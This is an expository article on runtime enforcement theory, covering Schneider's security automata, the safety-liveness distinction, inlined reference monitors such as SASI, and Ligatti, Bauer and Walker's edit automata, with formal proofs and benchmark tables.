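# Runtime Enforcement Theory: What Security Automata, Edit Automata and Shields Can Enforce

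## What does it mean to enforce a policy while a program runs?

Runtime enforcement means watching a program's actions as it runs and stepping in before one of them breaks a rule. Firewalls, operating systems and the virtual machines that run Java code all do it. Runtime enforcement theory, a branch of computer science, studies which rules such a mechanism can guarantee, however well it is built. It took its present form in 2000, when Fred Schneider of Cornell University proved a limit on monitors that can only halt the program. From 2002, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker at Princeton extended it to monitors that can also drop or add actions. The same questions now arise for machine-learning systems, where a monitor may intervene between a learned controller and a valve, or between a language model and the tools it calls.

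Suppose a user runs a downloaded program that they do not trust. To read a file or send a message, the program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. The call triggers a trap, a hardware switch that transfers control from the program to the operating system. A monitor in the code that handles the trap can then examine the request before the operating system acts on it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule only has to remember whether the program has read a file. If the program asks to send a message before reading any file, the monitor allows it. If the program then reads a file, the monitor allows that too and records the read. When the program next tries to send a message, the monitor ends the program before the message goes out.

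Enforcement differs from detection in the timing of that last step. A tool that reads the logs an hour later can find the same attempt to send, but by then the file's contents may be on somebody else's server.

Another approach is to rule out violations before the program starts. In proof-carrying code, which Schneider discusses, the supplier ships the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the first instruction. If the proof is valid, the user needs no monitor. But the proof is hard to produce. In the original scheme people wrote it by hand, and compilers can generate one only for certain policies. A monitor needs no proof, but its decisions can depend only on the actions so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done with other input. Schneider made this limit part of his definition of monitoring, which excludes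 compilers and theorem provers because they analyse the program's text to learn about all its possible runs. He left open how much power the extra information would add.

### Executions, policies and properties

An action is one step that the monitor can see, such as a file read or a valve command. An execution is a sequence of actions, finite if the program stops and infinite if it runs forever. A prefix is the first finitely many actions of an execution, and at any moment the monitor has seen only a prefix. The usual notation is a;b for action a followed by action b, and a dot (·) for the empty execution.

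A policy is a predicate on sets of executions. It takes the set of all executions a system might produce and passes or fails the system as a whole. A rule like "never open the payroll file" could be tested one run at a time, but Schneider deliberately chose the broader definition. If he had defined policies as the things monitors can check, his theorem about what monitors can enforce would have been true by definition.

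A property is a policy of the simpler sort, which one can check on each execution separately. In symbols, a policy Q is a property if there is a test P on single executions such that, for every set Σ of executions,

Q(Σ) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Σ: P(σ)

Access control is a property. If a program opens a diary file, sends a message and stops, that execution satisfies the payroll rule because the program never opened the payroll file. Nothing the program does in other executions can change that result.

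Information-flow policies restrict what an outsider can infer about a secret, and whether a system satisfies one can depend on its whole set of possible executions. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that holds a secret bit and nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit. All four combinations of secret and output can occur, so someone who sees a 0 cannot tell what the secret is. If we delete the two combinations in which secret and output differ, the remaining system always prints its secret. It violates the policy even though all its executions were possible in the original system, which satisfied it. Removing executions can never make a system violate a property, because a property tests each execution separately. A monitor that watches one run with secret 0 and output 0 cannot determine which system it is attached to, because that run is possible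 in both.

Engineers work around this by enforcing a stricter policy. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a different policy, one that implies no such flow occurs. The rule against sending after a file read is an example. It keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also stops a program that reads its own settings and then asks for an update.

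### Safety and liveness

The main division among properties, between safety and liveness, is older than the theory of monitors. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that he needed different techniques to prove two kinds of claim about programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, for instance that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the program eventually stops. In a later note on the paper, Lamport says he took both words from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems in which they mean something else.

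"Safety" does not have its everyday meaning here. "The program never prints the letter q" is a safety property, but "Every patient eventually receives the dose" is not, however harmful a missed dose would be.

The exact definitions came in the 1980s. In the form that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give for finite and infinite executions alike, P is a safety property if

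∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ: ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P(τ)

Here σ and τ stand for any executions, σ′ stands for a finite one, and σ′ ≼ σ means that σ′ is a prefix of σ (every finite execution is a prefix of itself). The formula means that every execution that breaks P has a finite prefix whose continuations all break P too. Once the program has opened the payroll file, the execution is a violation even if the program later closes or deletes the file.

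For liveness the definition comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. P is a liveness property if

∀σ′: ∃τ ≽ σ′: P(τ)

P is a liveness property if every finite prefix of an execution has some continuation that satisfies P. Termination qualifies, since any unfinished run might yet finish, and so does the guarantee that every request eventually gets an answer. Alpern and Schneider argue that the definition cannot be any looser. If no continuation of some finite prefix could satisfy P, that prefix would be a "bad thing" that P forbids, and P would be partly a safety property. They do not claim to have proved their definition correct, and doubt that anyone could, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well defined.

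A program violates a safety property at an identifiable step, so a monitor has a last moment at which to prevent the violation. A violation of a liveness property has no such step, since, for example, a user who has waited a very long time for a printer may still get it next.

Adding a deadline can change how a property is classified. "No user waits forever" is a liveness property, but Schneider observes that "no user waits more than a hundred steps" is a safety property, broken at step 101. The exact wording also matters. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) considers the rule that a program must release any resource it acquires, and do so within ten steps. If the program acquires the resource and stops for good eight steps later without releasing it, it breaks this rule, though it would not break a rule that only limits waiting. The release rule is not a safety property, because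 one more action would have repaired the execution. It is not a liveness property either, because no continuation can repair an execution that has gone eleven steps without a release.

Many properties are mixtures of this kind, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from any property P.

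1. Let S contain every execution whose finite prefixes can all still grow into something that satisfies P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P.
2. Let L contain the executions in P together with all the executions outside S. L is a liveness property. Any finite prefix either has a continuation in P, which is in L, or has none, in which case the prefix is itself outside S and so already in L.
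3. An execution that lies in both S and L must lie in P, because the only executions outside S that L added are the ones S excludes.

A small example from Ligatti and colleagues is the property that only the empty execution and a;a satisfy. It could describe a program that sends either both parts of a two-part message or neither, and then does nothing more. The property is not a safety property, because a violates it but can be extended to a;a, which satisfies it, and it is not a liveness property either, because no extension of a;a;a satisfies it. The construction splits the property as follows, where b is any other action.

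| Execution | Satisfies the property? | In the safety part S? | In the liveness part L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| · | yes | yes | yes |
| a | no | yes | no |
| a;a | yes | yes | yes |
| a;a;a | no | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |

So S, the safety part, consists of ·, a and a;a, which means the program may do nothing except a, and may do it at most twice. L, the liveness part, consists of every sequence except a single a, which means the program may not stop after exactly one a.

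A monitor that enforced only the safety part would catch the third a and any b, but it would let a program send the first half of the message and quit. If the monitor passes the first a on, the program may stop there, and if it halts the program, it may cut short a valid execution.

The decomposition is also less like a factorisation than it looks. Alpern and Schneider show in the same paper that, for any system with more than one state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The split into safety and liveness is useful because only a safety property guarantees that every violation contains a bad step.

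### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues treat a monitor as a transformer that takes in a sequence of attempted actions σ and outputs a sequence τ, which the outside world observes. They count enforcement as successful when the monitor meets two requirements.

- **Soundness.** Every output satisfies the property: P(τ), whatever σ was.
- **Transparency.** An execution that already satisfies the property keeps its meaning: if P(σ), then τ is equivalent to σ.

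Soundness alone is too weak a requirement, because a monitor that blocks every action of every program meets it. The monitor's output is always the empty execution, which Ligatti and colleagues assume satisfies any property of interest, since a program that has not started cannot have broken a rule yet. The monitor is therefore sound for the payroll rule, the two-part message, and every other property in the theory. Ligatti and colleagues use the term "conservative" for enforcement that only has to be sound. Schneider had already described the same problem in terms of policies. A mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces every looser policy it implies, and the strictest policy permits no executions.

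Transparency is what rules such monitors out. It is equally useless alone, since a monitor that lets everything through is perfectly transparent.

How strict transparency is depends on the definition of "equivalent", which the theory leaves open for each system. On many systems, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two unrelated files does not matter. A monitor that drops the redundant close therefore produces an equivalent execution. The only constraint is that equivalent executions must either both satisfy the property or both violate it. Some definitions also restrict timing. Precise enforcement requires the monitor to pass on each valid action before it considers the next, whereas effective enforcement allows delay. This choice greatly affects what a monitor can enforce.

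### What the theory takes for granted

All of these guarantees hold under three assumptions about how the monitor is connected to the program.

The monitor must see every relevant action, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. This requirement isn't met if the program can bypass the monitor through direct access to a hardware device, or if the policy writers overlook a relevant action. The rule about sending after reading works as intended only if "send" covers every way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

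The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, its stored state or its rules. An operating system gets this protection from hardware. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built a prototype called SASI that instead inserts the monitor into the program's own code, with variables that only the inserted instructions can access. This removes the need for a separate monitor, but the user must trust the tool that rewrites the code.

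Finally, the monitor must be able to intervene, at least by stopping the program from producing further actions. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, with a definite moment of violation, but no monitor of his kind can enforce it because halting the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is in execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps.

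## What can a monitor enforce if it can only stop the program?

Schneider defined a class of mechanisms called EM, for execution monitoring, which watch a program's steps and whose only response is to terminate the program when the next step would break the policy. The class includes firewalls, operating-system kernels and most hardware protection. Schneider proved that mechanisms in EM can exactly enforce only safety properties. John Rushby had argued something similar in 1989, but informally and only for the functions that an operating-system kernel provides. Schneider derived his result from three conditions that follow from how a halting monitor works.

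### Three conditions on the policy

A halting monitor decides whether to end an execution by examining only that execution. Any policy it enforces must therefore be a test on single executions, which a system satisfies when all of its executions pass. Such a policy is called a property, so a halting monitor can enforce only properties. Information-flow policies are not properties, and neither are policies about averages. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides that covers Schneider's result, gives the example of a rule that the average execution time must be three seconds. Whether a ten-second run is acceptable depends on how long the other runs take.

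The monitor also has no information about the future. Suppose that a finite execution τ′ fails P, but that some longer execution beginning with τ′ passes. As the program approaches the end of τ′, the monitor cannot determine whether the program will go on to complete the valid execution or stop. If the monitor lets the program finish τ′ and the program stops there, the result is a violation. The monitor therefore has to prevent τ′, and in doing so it also prevents the longer, valid execution. It can enforce the policy exactly only if this situation never arises:

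∀τ′: ¬P(τ′) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P(τ′;σ)

Here τ′ stands for any finite execution and σ for any execution, finite or infinite. The formula means that once a finite execution breaks the policy, all its continuations do too. Equivalently, every prefix of a valid execution is valid, and Schneider calls such a policy prefix-closed. This step depends on the possibility that the program stops at τ′. If the monitor could rely on the program always continuing, it could safely let τ′ pass, but EM by definition excludes such information about the program.

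The last condition concerns infinite executions. A monitor that ends a program does so after some finite number of actions, so every execution that breaks the policy must already break it at some finite point:

∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P(σ[..i])

where σ[..i] is the first i actions of σ. The rule that a program must eventually stop is prefix-closed, because every finite execution satisfies it, but it fails this condition. Only infinite executions break the rule, and none of their finite prefixes does. A monitor attached to a program that will run forever never reaches a step at which it should intervene.

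*Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, gives three example policies for a program that reads from and writes to two channels, one secret and one public. The policy "no public output after secret input" meets all the conditions, because a violation occurs at a specific output and nothing later can undo it. "Public output does not depend on secret input" is an information-flow policy, so it is not a property. The third policy requires the program to copy everything it outputs on the public channel to the secret channel. This is a property, but it is not prefix-closed, because a program that has just sent a 0 to the public channel violates the policy until it copies the 0 to the secret channel. If the policy required the copy before the public output, a halting monitor could enforce it by stopping any program that attempts a public output without a matching copy.

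### Why the conditions amount to safety

To prove that the policy is a safety property, let σ be any execution that breaks it. By the condition on infinite executions, some finite prefix σ[..i] also breaks the policy. Because the policy is prefix-closed, every continuation of σ[..i] breaks it too. Every violation therefore has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, so the policy is a safety property.

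The converse also holds, so for properties, Schneider's conditions are equivalent to the definition of safety. If a finite execution τ′ violates a safety property, then some prefix of τ′ has only violating continuations. Every continuation of τ′ is also a continuation of that prefix, so the property is prefix-closed. An execution counts as a continuation of itself, so the prefix also violates the property, which gives Schneider's condition that every violation shows after finitely many steps.

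The theorem proves that a policy has no EM mechanism if it is not a safety property, but leaves open whether every safety property has one.

### Security automata

Schneider also wanted a notation for specifying the policies that EM mechanisms can enforce. He used a class of machines that he and Bowen Alpern had described in 1987 as recognisers of safety properties, and named them security automata. A security automaton consists of:

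- a set Q of states, finite or countably infinite
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states
- a countable set I of input symbols, which here are the program's actions
- a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the set of states that the automaton may enter from a given state on a given input (2^Q is the set of all subsets of Q)

The automaton may be in several states at once. Its current set of states, Q′, starts as Q₀. When the automaton reads an input symbol s, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all states q in Q′. If the new set is empty, the automaton rejects the input. An execution is acceptable if the set never becomes empty, so the definition covers both finite and infinite executions.

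We turn the automaton into a monitor by running it alongside the program and giving it each action just before the program performs it. If the automaton can still be in at least one state after reading the action, the program may proceed. Otherwise, the monitor ends the program.

The automaton for "no Send after FileRead" has two states, q_nfr (no file read yet) and q_fr (file read), and it starts in q_nfr. In q_nfr, a FileRead moves it to q_fr, and every other action leaves it in q_nfr. In q_fr, Send has no transition, and every other action leaves it in q_fr. The table below shows how the automaton processes two inputs, Send;FileRead and FileRead;Send.

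| Input | Next action | States before | States after | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send;FileRead | Send | {q_nfr} | {q_nfr} | allows it |
| Send;FileRead | FileRead | {q_nfr} | {q_fr} | allows it |
| FileRead;Send | FileRead | {q_nfr} | {q_fr} | allows it |
| FileRead;Send | Send | {q_fr} | ∅ | ends the program |

Once the set of current states is empty, it stays empty, because no state is left to make a transition from. A rejected execution therefore has no acceptable continuation, which is why security automata recognise only safety properties. Conversely, for any safety property that some execution satisfies, we can build a security automaton whose states are the finite executions that can still be extended to satisfy the property.

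This general construction needs infinitely many states, and some safety properties cannot be enforced with fewer. Schneider's example is the rule that a variable x must at every step equal the sum of its earlier values, so the automaton must store a total that may grow without bound. He expected that the policies people want in practice would need only modest storage.

For policies with more complicated states, Schneider replaces the diagram with variables and rules for updating them. One of his examples is an access-control model that Butler Lampson introduced in 1974. The variables are a set of principals (users or processes), a set of objects and a set A of triples ⟨p, o, r⟩, each meaning that principal p holds right r over object o. If p attempts an operation on o that requires r, the automaton has a transition only if ⟨p, o, r⟩ is in A. Granting a right is also an action, and it adds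 a triple to A. The automaton allows it only if the principal granting the right holds the control right over the object. The creator of an object receives the control right automatically.

### Why the monitor cannot make a seller deliver

Schneider gives the example of an automaton for an online seller. The action pay(C) means that customer C requests and pays for a service, and serve(C) means that C receives it. After pay(C), the automaton's only transition is on serve(C), so the seller cannot do anything else, including take another customer's money, before serving C.

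But the seller can take the money and then do nothing. The program then produces no further action for the monitor to reject, and ending it has no effect because it has already stopped. If the seller attempts some other action, the monitor ends the program, and C still receives no service.

A customer would prefer a guarantee that service follows every payment. That rule is not prefix-closed, because pay(C);serve(C) satisfies it but its prefix pay(C) does not. A halting monitor can ensure that no customer pays without receiving service only by refusing every payment.

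### Why some safety properties have no monitor

Schneider's counterexample to the converse of his theorem is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, taken from Virgil Gligor's definition of availability. An automaton for this safety property must include the passage of time among its input symbols, for example as one clock tick per second. If the limit is 60 seconds, the automaton rejects the 61st tick of a wait because it has no transition for it, but the monitor cannot prevent that tick from happening.

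The definition of safety does not mention who or what produces the actions in an execution, but Schneider's use of automata as monitors assumes that ending the program stops any further input symbols. A limit on the wait for a resource, counted in execution steps, meets this assumption and is enforceable. It is not much use to the waiting user, though, because the monitor satisfies the policy by ending the program before the step that would exceed the limit, and the user never gets the resource.

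### Computable safety properties

Schneider's three conditions do not require the test P to be computable. For example, a rule might allow a program to launch only programs that eventually stop. This is a safety property, because each violation occurs at a launch and nothing can repair it afterwards. But a monitor for it would have to determine whether any given program ever stops, which is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves it.

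Ligatti and colleagues credit Viswanathan, Kim and others with adding the requirement that the property be computable. Viswanathan also showed that the computable safety properties are the same as the co-recursively enumerable (coRE) properties. A property is coRE if some algorithm that reads an execution action by action will report any violation after a finite time. The algorithm doesn't have to confirm that an execution is valid.

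Even if an algorithm can eventually report every violation of a rule, a monitor may be unable to enforce it. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that a program may launch only programs that run forever. An algorithm can report every violation by running a copy of the launched program until it stops. But a monitor must decide before it allows the launch, and waiting for the copy to stop would delay every valid launch forever. Ligatti and colleagues' version of the condition is stricter and excludes this rule too, because it requires an algorithm that decides P for every finite execution.

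They state their theorem for truncation automata, which are halting monitors that transform one execution into another. A truncation automaton has a transition function δ: Q × A → Q ∪ {halt}, where A is the set of actions. For each action that the program attempts, the automaton either outputs the action and moves to a new state or halts the program. According to the theorem, some truncation automaton enforces P, while leaving every valid execution exactly as it was, if and only if

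1. P is a safety property,
2. P(·) holds, so the empty execution is valid, and
3. an algorithm decides P(σ) for every finite execution σ.

The following monitor shows that these conditions are sufficient. It stores the execution so far and, before each new action, checks whether the execution would still satisfy P with that action added. If not, it halts the program. The empty execution is valid, and the monitor only extends one valid execution to another, so its output is valid at every finite point. An infinite output is also valid, because any violation of a safety property appears in a finite prefix. Valid executions pass through unchanged because all their prefixes are valid.

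Now suppose a truncation automaton enforces P. If the program does nothing, the output is empty, so the empty execution must be valid. We can decide whether a finite execution satisfies P by simulating the automaton on it, because the automaton outputs the whole execution exactly when it is valid. If an execution is invalid, the automaton must halt the program at some action in it. It also halts there in every execution that is identical up to and including that action, so none of those executions can be valid. P is therefore a safety property.

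The condition on the empty execution excludes exactly one computable safety property, the one that no execution satisfies. It is a safety property because every execution starts from the empty one, which no continuation can repair, and it is computable because the answer is always no. A monitor cannot enforce it, because even if it halts the program before the first action, it outputs the empty execution, which violates the property. Earlier work had assumed that the empty execution was valid, and Ligatti and colleagues proved that this assumption is necessary.

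Unlike Schneider's theorem, this one has a converse, because the two models make different assumptions about actions. In the model of Ligatti and colleagues, no action takes place until the monitor outputs it, so the model does not cover a clock tick, which the monitor cannot hold back.

A monitor can enforce slightly more if it only has to produce an equivalent execution rather than an identical one. Suppose that opening a file and closing it again has the same effect as doing nothing, and that a property allows only these two behaviors. It is not a safety property, because opening the file violates it and closing the file repairs the violation. A monitor can still enforce it by halting every program before its first action, because the empty output is equivalent to both valid executions. Ligatti and colleagues think such cases are probably uncommon on practical systems, and regard the theorem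 about identical executions as the better measure of what a halting monitor can do.

### Combining several monitors

Two halting monitors on the same program together enforce the conjunction of their policies. Suppose the monitor for policy R receives the actions that the monitor for policy P has let through. The monitor for R then outputs a prefix of an execution that satisfies P, and because P is prefix-closed, that prefix also satisfies P. An execution that satisfies both policies passes through both monitors unchanged. This argument assumes that the monitors can only stop the program, and it would fail if one of them could add an action that the other forbids.

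We can also merge the automata into one, which rejects an execution as soon as any of the originals would. Schneider recommends writing a system's policy as a collection of small automata, partly because a single large policy is hard to understand. In a distributed system, each computer can then run the automata for rules that concern only its own actions. This reduces communication, and enforcing each of those rules requires trusting only one machine.

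### Putting the monitor inside the program

A monitor in the operating system can check system calls with little overhead, because each call already causes a trap. Many of the actions that people want to control cause no trap, for example when a helper application uses part of a web browser. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper explain in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that a monitor in a separate area of memory also slows every relevant action, because the processor has to switch to the monitor and back and copy data between the program and the monitor.

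SASI (Security Automata SFI Implementation) avoids this overhead by making the monitor part of the program's own code. SFI, or software-based fault isolation, is an earlier technique that inserts checks to keep a program's memory accesses and jumps within fixed regions. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) generalised it to any policy that a security automaton can express. Schneider and colleagues call the result an inlined reference monitor. Strictly speaking, such a tool is outside EM because it modifies the program, but the inserted code enforces the same policies as a security automaton running alongside the program.

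Erlingsson and Schneider insert the automaton in four phases:

1. SASI places a copy of the whole automaton before every instruction of the program.
2. It evaluates as many of the conditions on the transitions as it can, given the instruction that follows each copy.
3. It deletes the transitions whose conditions are false.
4. It compiles what remains into instructions, including a call to a routine that halts the program when the automaton has no transition.

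Most instructions need no added code. Under "no Send after FileRead", for example, an addition is neither a read nor a send, so it cannot change the automaton's state and needs no check. To enforce this policy, the Java version of SASI adds only two instructions before each file read, which record the read in a variable, and three before each send. Those three load the variable, skip ahead if no read has occurred, and otherwise call the halting routine.

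A monitor inside the program also needs protection from the program. In the Java version, the language's type rules prevent the program from accessing the monitor's variables or jumping past its checks, though the policy must also forbid features such as loading new classes at run time. Intel x86 machine code offers no such protection, so the x86 version always adds a memory-protection policy to the user's policy, restricting where the program may write and jump. Erlingsson and Schneider argue informally that this added policy also protects itself. Only a write, jump, call or return could corrupt the monitor, and SASI puts a check before every one of these, so the first instruction to corrupt the monitor would have to get past a check that was still intact. The argument assumes that the code comes from the gcc compiler, which follows certain conventions.

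To measure the slowdown on x86, they enforced only the memory-protection policy and compared SASI with MiSFIT, a tool built specifically for that policy. The table gives running times as multiples of the unmodified program's, averaged over 30 runs on a 266 MHz Pentium II.

| Benchmark | MiSFIT | SASI |
|---|---|---|
| Page-eviction hotlist (memory-intensive) | 2.378 | 3.643 |
| Logical log-structured disk | 1.576 | 1.654 |
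| MD5 message digest | 1.331 | 1.363 |

On two of the three programs, SASI was nearly as fast as the specialised tool. Overhead was highest for the hotlist program because it makes many indirect memory accesses, each of which needs a check. The policy tested applies to some of the most common instructions in a program, so a rule about file reads and sends would require far fewer checks.

Erlingsson and Schneider used SASI to rebuild the SecurityManager of Java 1.1, the component that checked whether a program could perform sensitive operations. Their automaton took about four pages to specify. It placed checks at the same points in the Java libraries as Sun's version and called the same checking functions. The two versions had no statistically significant difference in overhead on small benchmarks. The SASI version was easier to change, since adding a check at a new point required only an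 edit to the automaton, whereas Sun's version required a new release of Java.

Even so, Erlingsson and Schneider concluded that neither prototype could become a practical tool. The policy language could not store a value such as a text string in the automaton's state, so it was awkward to require a program to use the same string in a series of operations. x86 machine code also has no explicit notion of a function call, so policy writers had to recognise calls from patterns of instructions, which was laborious and error-prone. Schneider and colleagues describe a second generation of tools, PoET and PSLang, that worked only on Java code.

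Erlingsson and Schneider (2000), in *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*, applied inlined monitors to stack inspection, a more complicated policy that Java already enforced. It applies when a program combines code from sources that the user trusts to different degrees. Before a sensitive operation, Java examines the chain of calls that led to it and checks that all the code responsible has sufficient permission. Without this check, untrusted code could delete a file by calling trusted code that deletes it. Erlingsson and Schneider generated inlined monitors from two formulations of the policy, and one performed competitively with the less flexible mechanism built into the Java virtual machine.

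Even if the inlined monitor enforces its policy faithfully, any weakness in the policy remains. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann note in *Beyond Stack Inspection* that earlier research had found stack inspection itself to be flawed.

Vanoverberghe and Piessens point out in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* that finding every relevant action in a program's code is also difficult. In an object-oriented language, for instance, the method a call runs may depend on an object that exists only at run time, so a tool that searches the code for one method's name can miss calls that reach it another way.

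Later tools reduced the overhead on x86. *Strato* (Zeng, Tan and Erlingsson, 2013) enforced a policy that confined a program's reads and writes and restricted its jumps to the intended paths. Its overhead on the SPECint2000 benchmark programs was 19.90% on 32-bit x86 and 25.34% on 64-bit x86. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from the SASI experiments, because the programs and the policy differ.

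## What does a monitor gain by suppressing and inserting actions?

Schneider's security automaton reads an execution and accepts or rejects it. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) introduced the idea that a monitor transforms executions. Such a monitor can halt the program, suppress an action by dropping it while the program continues, or insert actions that the program never attempted.

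Inlined reference monitors and a system for Java by Evans and Twyman could already suppress and insert actions, because they could run arbitrary code when a program was about to break a rule. But nobody had worked out which policies such tools could enforce. The answer depends on how strictly we define enforcement and on what information the monitor has about the program.

### Four kinds of automaton

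Each automaton has a set of states and a starting state q₀. At any moment it is in some state q and has a sequence σ of attempted actions still to process. One step has the form

(σ, q) —τ→ (σ′, q′)

which means that the automaton outputs τ, moves to state q′ and has σ′ left to process. If the next action is a, so that the remaining input is a;σ′, the possible steps are:

| Step | In symbols | Condition | Which automata have it |
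|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | (a;σ′, q) —a→ (σ′, q′) | δ(a, q) = q′, and ω(a, q) = + if the automaton has an ω | all four |
| Suppress | (a;σ′, q) —·→ (σ′, q′) | δ(a, q) = q′ and ω(a, q) = − | suppression, edit |
| Insert | (a;σ′, q) —τ→ (a;σ′, q′) | γ(a, q) = (τ, q′) | insertion, edit |
| Halt | (a;σ′, q) —·→ (·, q) | neither δ nor γ has a value for a and q | all four |

A truncation automaton has only the transition function δ. A suppression automaton also has ω, which determines whether each transition outputs the action (+) or drops it (−). An insertion automaton has δ and γ, where γ gives a finite sequence of actions to insert. An edit automaton has all three functions. To keep the automaton deterministic, δ and γ are never both defined for the same action and state.

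When an automaton inserts an action, the action the program attempted stays at the front of the input, so the automaton still has to deal with it. Suppose a monitor must back up every file before a program deletes it. When the program attempts a delete, the automaton inserts a backup and moves to a new state, in which it accepts the delete. An edit automaton could also replace the delete with a move to the recycle bin by inserting the move and then suppressing the delete.

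A suppression automaton doesn't need to halt, because it can suppress every further action, and an edit automaton doesn't need to accept an action, because it can insert a copy and suppress the original. Ligatti and colleagues keep both steps because they make automata simpler to write and usually faster to run.

Every step in the table needs a next action, so an automaton cannot act after the program has stopped. The model also treats the program's attempted actions as a fixed sequence, unaffected by the monitor's edits. But a real program may crash or behave differently if one of its actions is suppressed. The workshop version of *More Enforceable Security Policies* suggests that the monitor could raise an exception, which the program could catch and recover from, but it reports no experience yet with programming this way.

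### Three definitions of enforcement

Ligatti and colleagues define three kinds of enforcement in the 2003 report *Edit Automata*. In their definitions, Σ is the set of executions the program may attempt, and τ is the automaton's whole output for input σ.

- An automaton conservatively enforces P if, for every σ in Σ, it finishes processing σ after finitely many steps and P(τ) holds.
- It precisely enforces P if it also outputs valid executions in lockstep. That is, if P(σ) holds, then for every i the automaton outputs exactly σ[..i], the first i actions of σ, before it considers the next action.
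- It effectively enforces P if it conservatively enforces P and, whenever P(σ) holds, τ ≅ σ.

The symbol ≅ stands for the system's equivalence relation on executions. It has to be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and it must respect the property:

σ ≅ σ′ ⇒ (P(σ) ⇔ P(σ′))

An automaton may omit redundant actions, reorder independent ones, or replace some actions with others that have the same effect. For example, opening a network connection and then sending data over it could be equivalent to a single instruction that does both.

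Precise enforcement implies effective enforcement, because every execution is equivalent to itself. Effective enforcement is looser because the output may differ from the input and may come later. Precise enforcement is often the right standard for interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can continue.

The 2002 work defined only conservative and precise enforcement, and Bauer and colleagues considered neither satisfactory on its own. Precise enforcement forbids even harmless edits, while a monitor can conservatively enforce every property by halting every program. The researchers were still working on a definition between the two, which appeared in the 2003 report.

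### Why editing adds nothing to precise enforcement on uniform systems

A system is uniform if the program may attempt any sequence of its actions. Someone who monitors a downloaded program without analysing it first has to make this assumption. Ligatti and colleagues proved that on uniform systems, truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata all precisely enforce exactly the same properties, namely the computable safety properties. (Their model covers only finite executions and assumes that the empty execution is valid.)

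A truncation automaton can enforce every such property, and so can the other three, because they can behave like one by never suppressing or inserting actions.

To see why they can enforce nothing else, consider the rule that a program must close every file it opens. It is not a safety property, because the execution open is invalid but open;close is valid. When the program attempts open, the automaton has these options:

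| Automaton's response to open | If the program then stops | If the program then attempts close |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | fails, because the output is open | succeeds |
| Suppress it | succeeds | fails, because open had to appear before the automaton considered close |
| Insert other actions | may succeed | fails, because the output does not match the input |
| Halt the program | succeeds | fails, because the automaton has cut off a valid execution |

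Each response fails in at least one of the two cases. The automaton must respond to `open` before it can distinguish the cases, and both are possible on a uniform system.

The same proof works for any other property that is not a safety property. Such a property has an invalid execution with a valid continuation. The automaton cannot edit anything before the last action of the invalid execution, because the program may go on to produce the valid continuation. At the last action, it must either output an invalid execution or edit one that may turn out to be valid. Suppressing the action and inserting it later does not help, because precise enforcement does not allow the delay.

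A precise enforcer on a uniform system can therefore edit an execution only when no valid continuation remains, and at that point halting the program is enough to enforce the property. Suppression may still be more convenient for the user, since the program can continue without the forbidden action, but the definition of precise enforcement does not take this into account.

### What a monitor can do if it knows more about the program

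A nonuniform system excludes some sequences of actions. We may know that a program cannot produce them because a type checker or other analysis has ruled them out, or a tool has rewritten the program. Suppose a tool has rewritten a program to close all its files wherever it can exit. A truncation automaton can then accept open, because a close will always follow. On a nonuniform system, a truncation automaton can let an invalid execution continue if it can determine that every possible continuation will become valid at some point.

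Suppression and insertion also become useful. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a program that can acquire a resource, use it and release it, and that has only three possible executions:

- acquire;release
- acquire;use;release
- acquire;use;use;release

A published policy of at most two uses allows these executions. Suppose the owner of the resource then finds a bug that keeps the system from handling the load, and wants to limit programs to one use without changing the published policy. A truncation automaton can't enforce the new limit, because if it halts the program at the second use, the program never releases the resource. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and accept everything else, so the output is acquire;use;release.

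An insertion automaton can produce the same output. When the program attempts a second use, the automaton inserts release and then halts the program.

Suppose the rule requires at least one use, so that acquire;release is the only invalid execution of the three. An insertion automaton accepts each action, but if the program attempts release without having used the resource, the automaton inserts use first. A suppression automaton cannot enforce this rule. Given acquire;release, it could produce a valid output only by suppressing acquire, which would leave nothing for the program to use or release. But it would also have to suppress acquire in the two valid executions, because all three start the same way.

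Insertion automata are strictly more powerful than suppression automata as precise enforcers on nonuniform systems. An insertion automaton can precisely enforce any property that a suppression automaton can by simulating the suppression automaton until it first drops an action or halts the program. At that point, the execution must be invalid, because a precise enforcer never edits a valid one. The suppression automaton must still produce a valid output, so there is some valid way to complete the output so far. The insertion automaton tries finite sequences of actions until it finds one that completes the output validly, then inserts it and halts the program. The search always ends because such a sequence exists and the property is computable.

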